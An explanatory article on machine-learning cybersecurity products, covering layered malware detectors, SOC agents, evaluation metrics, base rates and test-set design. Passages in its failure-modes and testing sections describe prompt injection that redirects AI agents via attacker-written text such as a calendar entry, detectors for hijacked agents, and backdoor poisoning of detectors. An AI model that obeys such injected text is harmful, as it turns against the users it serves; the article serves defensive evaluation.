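# Machine learning in cybersecurity products: how it is tested, attacked and assured

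## What learned security products do and how they can fail

Many computer security products now use machine learning. Older products follow rules and lists that experts write by hand; a learned product also scores files, messages or events with a statistical model that its vendor has fitted to past examples. IBM researchers began trying neural networks on viruses in 1996, and learned spam filters date from the early 2000s (Musser and Garriott, 2021, *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*). Products built on language models are newer. Some investigate alerts, and others screen what AI systems read. Most of these products are built around a detector, a model that gives an item a score and flags it when the score passes a threshold.

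### The main kinds of product

File and attachment scanners check programs and documents for malware, ideally before anyone opens them. Phishing filters check messages and the pages they link to for signs of phishing. Microsoft Defender for Office 365 applies learned models to an email's header, body text and links. Another feature learns whom each employee normally corresponds with, so it can detect a stranger posing as a regular contact.

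Network detectors watch the traffic between machines. Some look for traffic that resembles earlier attacks. Others, called anomaly detectors, build a baseline of normal traffic and flag departures from it, so in principle they can catch an attack nobody has seen before. But normal traffic varies so much that they also raise false alarms, and Musser and Garriott say many organisations therefore use them only as a supplement.

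Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on laptops and servers, records what programs do and can stop them. It catches unknown malware by its behaviour. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved AI agents on company computers, gives two examples of such behaviour: a document editor that starts a shell (a program for typing commands to the operating system), and a process that injects code into another.

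All of these products raise alerts, and in larger organisations a team called the security operations centre (SOC) investigates them. In the first stage, triage, an analyst closes or escalates each alert, and most are closed. Language-model assistants answer the analyst's questions, while agents run the investigation themselves. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tests such agents by giving each one a single alert and a live log system to search.

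Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) complain in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* that vendors publish little beyond marketing about how their SOC agents work. During a fourteen-month study, two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university SOC and built an agent that reads a ticket, queries the logs, looks up suspicious addresses in outside reputation services and drafts a report. The agent can read the SOC's systems but cannot change them, and a human analyst decides. In more than 90% of cases, analysts reused its output in the report that closed the ticket. A faulty run cannot damage the systems the agent reads, and Banstola and colleagues reason that it only wastes an investigation. But if an analyst copies a mistaken "harmless" verdict into the ticket, the SOC misses an intrusion. Such over-reliance is a central concern among the SOC practitioners studied in *From Chasing Ghosts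 to Missed Attacks* (2026).

Another kind of product protects AI agents. An agent that handles email or reads web pages takes in text written by strangers, which may include instructions meant for the agent. A prompt-injection filter is a small detector that screens each piece of text before the agent reads it and drops what it flags. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) observes that this is the easiest defence to deploy, because it needs no change to the agent or its model. The filter can fail by letting hostile text through or by raising a false alarm, which can end a legitimate task. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) points out that evaluations seldom measure false alarms.

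### From examples to a score

Early spam filters are a simple example of the procedure. Engineers collected emails, labelled each one spam or legitimate, and split them into words. For each word, they calculated the probability that an email containing it was spam. When a new email arrived, the filter combined the probabilities of its words into one score and blocked the email if the score exceeded a preset threshold. The emails are the examples, and the words are the features, which are the measurable properties the model uses.

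A modern file detector has the same parts on a larger scale. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset of more than 3.2 million files that people had submitted to VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 antivirus products on each file. The team labelled a file malicious if five or more unrelated products detected it, and harmless if none did on a fresh scan at least 30 days after submission. They discarded everything in between, so the dataset omits the files on which antivirus products disagree most. A program then turned each file into 2,568 numbers describing features such as its size, headers, text strings and signing certificate. The team trained a model on a year of these files, using hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

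The model flagged 94.48% of the malicious files from the following twelve weeks (its detection rate) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). The two rates should be read together because both depend on the threshold. Raising it produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Even a 1% false-positive rate may be far too high, since it means 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless files. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware tasks need a rate below 0.1%.

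The model was also tested on two harder sets of files. One had 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal had missed at first, and the other had 2,709 files from malware families absent from the training data. Average precision is roughly the share of flagged files that are malicious, taken across all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.997 on the ordinary test, 0.899 on the new families and 0.572 on the files the antivirus products had missed. The scores fell partly because each hard set mixed its malicious files with some 303,000 harmless ones, and precision tends to be lower when malicious files are rare. But the model scored much higher on the new families even though they were the rarer of the two, so the files that antivirus products had missed are harder to detect.

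A signature, by contrast, is a specific sequence of bytes or text that an analyst has taken from known malware. A file either contains it or does not, so there is no score to adjust. Signatures are fast and seldom wrong about what they match, but malware that rewrites its own code with each copy can escape them. A learned model can still recognise features that the copies share, but its judgement is a matter of probability, and it will sometimes flag an ordinary file as malware.

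### One attachment, layer by layer

Products combine the two methods. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built an open layered detector called OBELISK to study such designs. Their paper, *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, describes the usual order as signatures, then a static model, then a model of behaviour.

The signature layer runs first and takes hundredths of a second. It compares the file with a list of known malware and often with a list of known harmless programs. If the file is on either list, the product blocks or passes it without further checks. This file is on neither, so it goes to the static model, which examines the file without running it and takes a fraction of a second. The designer can give this layer two cut-offs. If *p* is the model's estimate of the probability that the file is malicious and δ is a small number, the product passes the file when *p*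 ≤ δ, blocks it when *p* ≥ 1 − δ, and forwards it to the next layer only when *p* lies between the two. With a single cut-off for blocking, every harmless file would have to continue to the slowest layer.

There the product runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, and records its network connections, its changes to files and its requests to the operating system. A second model scores that record. The analysis usually takes several seconds or more, and it can miss malware, because some malware detects the sandbox and stays inactive until the time limit expires. Microsoft says its Safe Attachments sandbox typically finishes scanning email attachments within 15 minutes. Under one setting, the employee can read the message in the meantime, with a placeholder where the attachment will be. If the sandbox finds the file malicious, the message goes into quarantine, where by default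 only administrators can review or release it. Vendors' analysts also examine some files by hand, looking for new threats and for harmless programs that the models misjudge.

When Microsoft's email product finds a malicious attachment, it adds the file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) to a shared reputation list. It can then identify the next copy, in any customer's mail, with a quick lookup instead of a slow sandbox analysis. It can also remove copies it has already delivered.

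A case from October 2017 shows how one layer hands over to the next. A user in St Petersburg downloaded newly released ransomware disguised as a Flash update. According to Microsoft (2017), cloud models that used only the file's metadata, a short description of it, rated the file as suspicious, but not enough to block it. The cloud service then had the user's computer lock the file, upload it and wait while other models examined the full file.

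Layers that need little computation run first because most items are easy to classify, and the more demanding layers could not keep up with all of them. But if an early layer wrongly passes a file, the later layers, which have more information, never examine it. Detection also depends on the customer's settings, so two organisations with the same licence may be running quite different detectors. Microsoft warns that turning off cloud protection in its antivirus leaves only the models on the computer. Turning off sample submission limits the cloud's file analysis to metadata.

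### Ways of failing

A detector can fail with no attacker involved, because every threshold allows some error. In one of Liu's tests, a widely used prompt-injection filter gave its maximum score to a routine message confirming a password change, a score that would have halted the user's task.

Concept drift is change over time in malicious or harmless material that makes a trained model less accurate. Attackers revise their malware, and ordinary users change their behavior. When millions of employees began working from home in 2020, many anomaly detectors were relying on a baseline that no longer matched normal activity. *FARM* (2026) cites a study of Android malware in which a model's performance fell from 99% to 76% within six months. Drift can be slower. The EMBER2024 model performed well for twelve weeks against new versions of familiar malware, but did worse against unfamiliar families.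 The usual remedy is to retrain on fresh samples, which is slow and costly because experts must label them, as *Trident* (2026) notes.

Evasion means changing a malicious input so that it gets past a trained detector and still does its harm. This is harder in security than in image recognition, where an attacker can alter pixels freely, because an altered program must still run. The changes need not be sophisticated, though. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that researchers looked at 4,600 samples a commercial phishing-page detector had marked uncertain and found 100 that attackers had disguised, mostly by simple means such as cropping or blurring images.

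Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data or labels a model learns from. Some attacks aim to degrade the whole model. In a 2008 demonstration, researchers filled spam with words common in legitimate mail, and a filter trained on it began blocking legitimate messages. Targeted poisoning changes the verdict on a few chosen items. A backdoor makes the model misjudge anything that contains a hidden pattern, which the attacker can then add to malware. The attacker does not always need to control the labels. Anyone can submit files to the shared platforms where developers get training data, and antivirus verdicts then supply the labels, much as they did for EMBER2024.

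Prompt injection is text placed in material a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. A typical case is a calendar entry whose description, written by an outsider, redirects an agent that was only supposed to check its user's schedule. If a filter screens what the agent reads, the injected text must evade the filter and then influence the model. Shire and Kim measure only whether the text evades the filter, which does not prove that the agent would have followed the instruction. SOC agents are particularly exposed to this attack because investigating an incident means reading material that the attacker wrote.

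### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate which changes will lower the score. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, either scores or verdicts alone, and adjusts the input by trial and error. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 attempts. A transfer attack avoids most of those attempts. The attacker builds a substitute model, finds an input that defeats it, and tries that input on the real target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

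Testers use white-box attacks mainly to find the worst case. Real attackers can plausibly gain partial knowledge of a product, because vendors install signatures and static models on customers' own machines, where Ponte and colleagues assume a determined attacker can extract them. Models in the vendor's cloud are harder to steal, though an attacker can still query them. Black-box access takes little effort. Malware authors often try early versions on public scanning services, and *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) describes how the EDR vendor CrowdStrike looks for customers who have obtained its products to rehearse intrusions against them. A buyer should therefore assume that serious attackers have already tried their tools on the product.

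### Who can vouch for a product

Assurance is evidence and argument that a product does what its vendor claims under stated conditions. The vendor has the most information, including the training data, the thresholds, the internal scores, and reports from thousands of customers. But it also has the strongest reason to publish selectively, and outsiders can only partly infer how commercial detectors are built.

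Independent test laboratories run products on their own collections of malicious and harmless files and publish detection rates and false-positive counts. These results give little information about how well a product resists an attacker who adapts. A regulator can demand documents and incident reports that no customer would get, but it rarely observes the detector in operation.

Only the buyer sees how the product works with the buyer's own mail, unusual software and analysts. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises testers in that setting to measure first what fraction of the hostile behaviour appears in the logs, and then what fraction of the logged behaviour the product detects. Otherwise, a missing log source can be mistaken for a weak model. Testers should also record software versions, rule sets and enabled log sources, and count detections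 separately from alerts that reached an analyst. Microsoft recommends that customers who commission a trial attack on their systems run it once with human analysts engaged and once without, because good analysts can mask a poor detector's failures.

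## Turning a vendor's detection claim into numbers that can be tested

A vendor's claim that its product "stops 99% of unknown threats" is too vague to test. An unknown threat might be a file from a malware family absent from the training data, or a file that every other antivirus product has missed, and the EMBER2024 model scored very differently on those two. "Stops" might mean that the product blocks a file before it runs, or that it raises an alert an hour later. To make the claim testable, the buyer has to agree with the vendor on the inputs, the period, the threshold, the product settings, the attacker, and whether the number describes one model or the whole product.

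The choice of test files can change a detection rate a great deal. EMBER, the public malware detector that preceded EMBER2024, detected more than 98.2% of malicious files in its developers' own test, at a false-positive rate below 1%. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran a later version on two other collections of real malware, and it flagged 73.4% of one and 42.1% of the other. The threshold also affects the rate. With a false-positive rate below 0.1%, the original EMBER model detected about 93%, so its developers could have advertised either figure.

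A buyer should ask which model each of a vendor's numbers applies to. For example, Microsoft's paper *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes one of the company's own products, an agent that re-examines security incidents for malicious activity that earlier alerts missed. The abstract gives a precision of 80.1% from customer feedback and a score of 0.78 on an expert-graded test. The agent used the language model GPT-4.1 for the first result and the newer GPT-5.4 for the second. With GPT-4.1, it scored about 0.65 on the expert-graded test.

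*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) is a good example of a study that states its attacker and threshold. It tests detectors that read records of AI agents' tool calls to find agents hijacked by prompt injection. The assumed attacker controls the text that tools return to the agent, has no access to the agent's model or the detector, and does not adapt to the detector. The detector scores each session once, after it has ended, and sends any alert to an analyst. A "detection" therefore means that the analyst can find the hijack afterwards, when any stolen money may already be gone. The main threshold was set on training data, at the level that flagged 80% of the attacks there, and was not changed for the test. This matters because a tester who picks the threshold after seeing the results will nearly always report better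 performance than the customer will get.

A testable version of the advertisement might read:

> Between 1 March and 31 May, testers ran version 8.2 of the product with cloud protection on and the default blocking threshold. It blocked at least 99% of the malicious Windows programs that reached the test computers and came from families first seen after that version's release. It blocked no more than one in 100,000 harmless programs. The testers used the malware as they found it and did not alter it to evade the product.

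The sentence about harmless programs is essential, because a product can reach 100% detection by blocking everything.

### The three rates

A test with known answers sorts every item into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are malicious items that the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are malicious items that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless items that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless items that it passes. Then:

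- detection rate = TP / (TP + FN)
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)

The detection rate uses only the malicious items and the false-positive rate only the harmless ones, so neither depends on how many of each the tester collected. Precision uses both groups, so it depends on their proportions.

To see how, write *D* for the detection rate, *F* for the false-positive rate and *π* for the share of all items that are malicious (the base rate). Among *N* items, *πN* are malicious and the detector flags *DπN* of them. The other (1 − *π*)*N* are harmless and it flags *F*(1 − *π*)*N* of those. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts cancels *N* and gives

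precision = *πD* / (*πD* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an alert given malware into the probability of malware given an alert. It is easier to work out mentally when rearranged as the ratio of true to false alerts, which equals *π*/(1 − *π*) times *D*/*F*. If one item in 100,000 is malicious, the detection rate must be about 100,000 times the false-positive rate for half the alerts to be real.

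### Why rare attacks defeat good detectors

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to security. He imagined a small site that produces a million audit records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions (two intrusions, each affecting ten records). Even a detector that catches all 20 needs a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to a more realistic 70% reduces that share only to 58%. The false-positive rate matters more. If it rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even when the detector catches all 20 records, and Axelsson expected people to ignore the alarms at that point.

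He chose these traffic figures himself and called them subjective, but the argument depends only on attacks being rare. He thought attacks would become rarer as faster computers produced more logs.

The same calculation works for a file scanner. In this example, an organisation's scanner checks 10 million files a day, of which 100 are malicious. The first row below uses the EMBER2024 model's published rates, and the second uses a hypothetical stricter setting.

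| Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Misses a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94.48% | 1% | about 94 | about 100,000 | about 6 | about 0.09% |
| 80% | 0.001% | 80 | about 100 | 20 | about 44% |

The detector in the first row has the better detection rate, but no security team could use it on its own. If each alert took five minutes to review, reviewing them all would take more than a thousand analysts working eight-hour shifts. The second detector misses 14 more malicious files a day, but one person could review its alerts in about two shifts.

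Designers can avoid the problem by raising the base rate before events reach the model. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google's security team uses to do this. One of its detectors looks for reverse shells, in which a compromised machine connects out to the attacker and accepts commands. Deliberately loose rules cut 250 billion logged events a day to about 70,000, and a learned model flags about five of those. After the system merges duplicates, analysts get 0.48 tickets a day. The model thus flags about one in 14,000 of the events it receives, a rate that would produce some 18 million alerts a day on the raw log.

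The drawback is that an analyst sees an attack only if the rules keep it and the model then flags it. If the rules keep 95% of attacks and the model flags 95% of those, the whole system detects about 90%. A vendor that quotes only the model's rate therefore overstates the product's detection rate.

### Accuracy and the ROC curve

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. If 100 of 10 million files are malicious, a product that never flags anything is 99.999% accurate. The EMBER2024 model would be about 99% accurate on the same files, so it would score lower than a product that detects nothing.

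Other summary scores have a similar weakness. F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number. Weighted F1 averages the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless events, weighting each by its number of events, so harmless events dominate the score when attacks are rare. In *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026), several models tested on a dataset with few attacks had a weighted F1 of about 0.97, yet 57% of the events they flagged were false alarms.

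The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it (AUROC) is the probability that the detector gives a random malicious item a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is a fair measure of how well a model ranks items, but it doesn't account for the base rate. It also covers the whole range of false-positive rates, while the scanner in the example above can use only the very lowest, at the far left of the curve.

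In Abbasi and colleagues' measurements, one detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of only 0.076 when 2% of sessions were attacks, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. By the formula above, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of about 0.77 on a test set with 45% attacks. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets in the eleven published evaluations that the team audited, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

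Precision remains uncertain even after the base rate is corrected, because *F* depends on which harmless items the tester includes. When the team changed only the proportion of harmless sessions that resembled attacks, precision at the 2% attack rate ranged from 0.039 to 0.117. A buyer can put the vendor's *D* and *F* into the formula with an estimate of the local base rate, but the result is only a rough estimate until the product has run on local traffic. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists an unsuitable measure and a neglected base rate as separate pitfalls, and a vendor that chooses a suitable measure can still neglect the base rate.

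### How many test items are enough

Suppose a product catches all 300 malicious files in a test. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of catching them all would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So at 95% confidence, the test rules out miss rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. In general, if *n* tests produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the same confidence level. To support a claim of 99.9% detection, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 malicious files and no misses.

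Testing a false-positive rate takes far more files. To show that its rate is below 0.001%, a product must scan about 300,000 harmless files without a false alarm. A product that raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless files could still have a rate of 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 false alerts a day in the example above.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Three hundred variants of one malware family are closer to a single test repeated 300 times, so the real uncertainty is much larger than the formula gives.

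Freitas and Gharib publish their uncertainty, which vendors seldom do. Customers graded 1,088 of the agent's alerts and confirmed 871, a precision of 80.1%, with a 95% interval from 77.6% to 82.3%. Alerts about attackers' first entry into a network received only 118 grades, and their interval is 64.1% to 80.2%. These intervals account only for random variation. The grades came from 208 of the tens of thousands of organisations that have the product, and customers who grade alerts may differ from those who don't.

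Misses are harder to count because customers can't grade alerts they never received. Microsoft's team took ten complex incidents, removed the alerts for one phase of each attack at a time, and checked whether the agent could recover the missing activity from the raw logs. With GPT-5.4, the agent recovered about two thirds of it. The sample is small and the team chose only complex incidents, so this figure deserves much less weight than the precision.

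Analysts' verdicts also contain errors. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 analysts in a European SOC on six cases built from real alarms in their own systems. The analysts were right 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations matched the real cause. Any precision figure based on customers' verdicts will count some false alarms as true and some true alarms as false.

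### What analysts say about false alarms

The best-known study of false alarms is *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022). Fourteen of the 20 practitioners in its survey agreed that their tools often raise false alarms. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, and interviews with 21 practitioners suggested it is less damning than it sounds, because many of the alarms that analysts call false are "benign triggers", in which the rule matched what its author intended but the activity was legitimate. One customer sold a folding table called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

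A detection claim has to define a true alert, because a vendor and a customer using different definitions could calculate precision figures from the same log that differ by a factor of thousands. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports on an American supercomputing centre whose nine-person SOC received 115 million network alerts in about four years, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day, although from 2020 an automatic system dealt with some of them. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected with successful attacks, at least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers. Precision is therefore 0.01% if only successful attacks count, about 27% if attempts count too, and about 76% if every correctly matched event counts.

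The system also missed attacks, as four of the 11 successful ones in that period were undetectable from network alerts. These figures come from one unusually open research network where hand-written rules raised the alerts, so they are good evidence about the work that alerts create but weak evidence about learned detectors.

*Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2023), a set of 18 interviews, is the main source on practitioners' views of learned tools. The participants valued these tools for catching subtle patterns, but thought them prone to false alarms and hard to interpret. One manager compared their output to a car's "check engine light". Several said they would drop a tool over false positives but did not say the same about misses, reasoning that every tool misses something and another layer may catch it. Ten used learned tools and rules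 together, and six thought that learned tools should never work alone.

This tolerance of misses is understandable but bad for the market. Customers notice false alarms every day and may never learn of a miss, so a vendor can win contracts by raising the threshold. Only a test with known malicious items will show how many more of them the product then misses.

Distrust can also make a correct detection useless. In 2013, attackers stole card data from the American retailer Target. Its new malware detector had raised an alarm, and analysts in Bangalore passed it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The product could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned this feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues consider this a common choice, because most SOCs fear that an automatic response to a false alarm will disrupt the business. A claim about what the product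 "stops" does not apply when automatic response is turned off.

### Weighing a miss against a false block

A missed attack usually costs far more than a needless investigation, so *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) treats alert triage as a cost-sensitive decision. If *p* is the probability that an item is malicious, flagging it makes sense when *p* times the cost of a miss exceeds (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the detector should flag anything with a probability above about 0.1%, provided its scores are reliable as probabilities.

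In the table, moving from the strict setting to the loose one catches 14.48 more malicious files a day and adds about 99,900 false alerts, or roughly 6,900 for each extra catch. The loose setting is worth having only if a miss does more than about 6,900 times as much harm as a false alert. That may well be true for ransomware on a hospital's servers. But this calculation gives every false alert the same weight, however many there are in a day, and an overloaded team will start to overlook real alerts.

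Few organisations can estimate what a missed attack would cost them. Momeni and colleagues instead base the threshold on analysts' time. The system's designer chooses how many tickets the team can investigate each day, and software finds the threshold that would have produced that number on past logs. This keeps the workload manageable but doesn't measure how many attacks fall below the threshold, so a buyer who sets a product up this way still needs to test the detection rate separately.

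A false alert takes up some of an analyst's time, but a false block may stop the payroll program from running. Many organisations will therefore want a higher threshold for blocking than for alerting, and the vendor should give a detection rate and a false-positive rate for each. If the vendor combines the detection rate from the alerting threshold with the false-positive rate from the blocking threshold, the product won't achieve both rates at either threshold.

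### Stating a robustness claim

All the rates so far apply to malware as the tester found it. Vendors need to make a separate claim about resistance to evasion, and buyers rarely ask for one. Only four of the 18 practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed named such resistance as a factor in choosing a tool. Researchers often leave it out too. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited tested a detector against attackers who adapt to it.

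A statement such as "98% resistant to adversarial attacks" means little, because the success rate depends on the attack as much as on the detector. Košťál and Jureček collect published results for several programs that alter malware automatically. One of them, AMG, evaded the EMBER detector 53.84% of the time but commercial antivirus products only 2.31% of the time on average. A vendor that tested with AMG alone could report almost 98% resistance, yet random changes to the malware evaded the commercial products 11.65% of the time. The choice of attack mattered even more in a test on two unnamed commercial products. An attack called GAMMA succeeded 17.33% and 14.93% of the time, while a newer one, MalwareTotal, succeeded 92.63% and 98.52% of the time.

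A usable claim therefore specifies what the attacker knows (the whole model, its scores, or only its verdicts), what changes the attacker may make, how many queries are allowed for each file, and what share of files got through. That share should cover only files that the detector flagged before the changes and that still work as malware after them. EMBER missed 58% of one of Košťál and Jureček's collections without any changes to the files, and counting those misses would overstate the attacker's success.

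For example, a vendor might state that an attacker tried to get 300 previously detected Windows programs past version 8.2 at its default threshold, and that none got through. The vendor would also state that the attacker saw only verdicts, could add content to a program without changing what it does, and had 1,000 queries per file. By the 3/*n* rule, this result would support the claim that the attack the testers used succeeds less than about 1% of the time on files like the ones they chose.

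## Building a test set that predicts performance in use

A detection rate describes the files in the test, while a buyer wants to know about files that have not arrived yet. The rate is a good guide to those only if the test files are of the same kinds, in the same proportions, and as new to the model as next month's files will be. A tester therefore works in this order:

1. Define the population, for example all Windows programs that reach one company by email.
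2. Collect malicious and harmless items from the same sources and the same weeks.
3. Label the items, after waiting long enough for late discoveries.
4. Remove near-duplicates, so that one busy malware family does not decide the result.
5. Split the items by date and train the model only on the earlier ones.
6. Fix the threshold on the last part of the earlier period.
7. Run the detector once on the later items, with malware at a realistic share.

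Joyce and colleagues followed most of these steps when they built EMBER2024. Every day from 24 September 2023 to 14 December 2024, they listed the files that VirusTotal had received for the first time, and they looked up each file's verdicts again at least 90 days later. They drew 50,500 files from each of the 64 weeks, half of them malicious, with fixed quotas for six file formats. They used a similarity hash, which gives similar values to similar files, to skip any file that closely resembled one already chosen from the same week. They kept the last 12 weeks for the test.

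Even this careful dataset departs from the list in ways that matter to a buyer. Half of its files are malware, a higher share than any company receives. The 94.48% detection rate uses the threshold that gave a false-positive rate of exactly 1% on the test files, but a customer has to set the threshold before the files arrive. Even after near-duplicates were removed, twelve malware families supply 34% of the malicious files, while 3,124 families have five files or fewer, so the overall detection rate depends heavily on those twelve.

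Published research often gets these steps wrong. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, by Daniel Arp and colleagues, lists ten pitfalls and reviews 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and 73% had used information in training that would not be available in practice. The team picked the papers as typical examples, not at random, but it counted a pitfall only when the text, data or code made it clear. All 49 authors who answered a survey about the findings accepted that their own paper might have at least one pitfall. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* recommends reading the list and an older set of rules for malware experiments, which it considers a better use of a week than further tuning.

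### Training on the future

Testers usually evaluate a learned model with ten-fold cross-validation. They shuffle the data, split it into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test set. With malware, this lets the model train on samples newer than the ones it is tested on. If a new family appears in June, a model tested on it may already have trained on related samples from July and August.

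*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this helps. It tested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, in four ways, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores.

| How the team split the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| At random (ten-fold cross-validation) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training apps newer than test apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
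| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training apps older than test apps, both kinds from the same periods | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use, and both detectors did worst there. In the third row, a model can separate the two kinds of app by which version of Android's programming interface they call, without learning anything about malicious behavior.

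*TESSERACT* therefore sets three constraints. Every training item must be older than every test item. Within each test period, malicious and harmless items must come from the same dates. The share of malware in the test must match the best estimate of its share in the real world. For Android, estimates ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and *TESSERACT* uses 10%. Developers may train with a different share if that produces a better model.

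Precision depends on the share of malware in the test set. One version of MaMaDroid scored 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malicious and 0.30 when 10% were, although it caught the same proportion of the malware both times. MaMaDroid's developers had reported scores of up to 0.99 on data that was 86% malware.

To measure decay, Pendlebury and colleagues scored each month separately and summarised the curve as the "area under time":

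AUT(*f*, *N*) = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ [*f*(*x*ₖ) + *f*(*x*ₖ₊₁)] / 2, summed from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

Here *f*(*x*ₖ) is the score in month *k* and *N* is the number of months. The formula averages each pair of neighbouring months and then averages the results, so monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give 0.7. A perfect detector would get 1. Over 24 months, DREBIN got 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32, and a neural network with DREBIN's features 0.64.

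A single score for a long period can hide when performance declined. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the same study, followed DREBIN for four years after training. DREBIN's AUT was 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second, and 0.39 in both the third and the fourth. The neural network did better than DREBIN in the second year, but the two were level over all four years.

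These figures describe a model that nobody updated, and vendors update their products often. When the team retrained DREBIN every month on all the new apps, its four-year AUT rose from 0.50 to 0.79, but that required labels for 201,490 apps. Labelling only the 1% with the least certain predictions, 1,993 apps in all, raised it to 0.63. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, labelling the 1% would take about 25 days and labelling every app nearly seven years. A fair test of a product should follow the update schedule its customers will get.

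Android is probably a hard case. Kan and colleagues found much less drift in Windows programs, with an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and in PDF files, with 0.97 over ten weeks. But the Windows data counted a program as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus engines had flagged it, which leaves only the most recognisable malware. More than a third of the programs were malicious, which also raises F1. The comparison suggests that Windows malware changes more slowly, but it can't show by how much.

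Counting new features is a poor substitute for measuring detection over time. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that 85% of the distinct text features (such as permissions and web addresses) in the test period of an Android dataset never occur in the training year. Yet the 10,000 features that detectors typically use covered a median of 28% of an app's features in the training year and 27% afterwards. Most of the new features must therefore be ones that few apps share.

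### Clues to a sample's source

A test set with correct dates and proportions can still mislead if its malicious and harmless items come from different places. Arp and colleagues trained DREBIN on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores, and it detected 96.4% of the malware. When the malware also came from Google Play, it detected 84.6%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com, so the model had partly learned to recognise the store. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so a tester who checked only accuracy would have seen little sign of the problem.

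Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, ran a more drastic version of this experiment. They trained five Android detectors on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from other stores. On test apps with the same origins, the detectors' F1 scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.94. When the team tested them on harmless apps from the other stores and malware from Google Play, every detector scored below 0.09. Any tester can make the same swap, and if the score collapses, the detector was mostly recognising where the apps came from.

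The study began with two published datasets that met *TESSERACT*'s constraints and covered the same years. All five detectors did consistently better on the one that took its harmless apps from Google Play and most of its malware from a public malware collection. Chow and colleagues traced such differences to five choices: where the apps come from, which dates the tester uses, which years fall on each side of the split, how many antivirus engines must agree on a label, and how large the dataset is.

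Sample dates can be unreliable. An attacker can easily change the build date inside an Android app, and the date on which VirusTotal first received an app is a poor guide to when it appeared on Google Play. Those two sets of dates scored between 0.13 and 0.23 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Windows has no central store with release dates, which left few alternatives to the VirusTotal dates used in EMBER2024.

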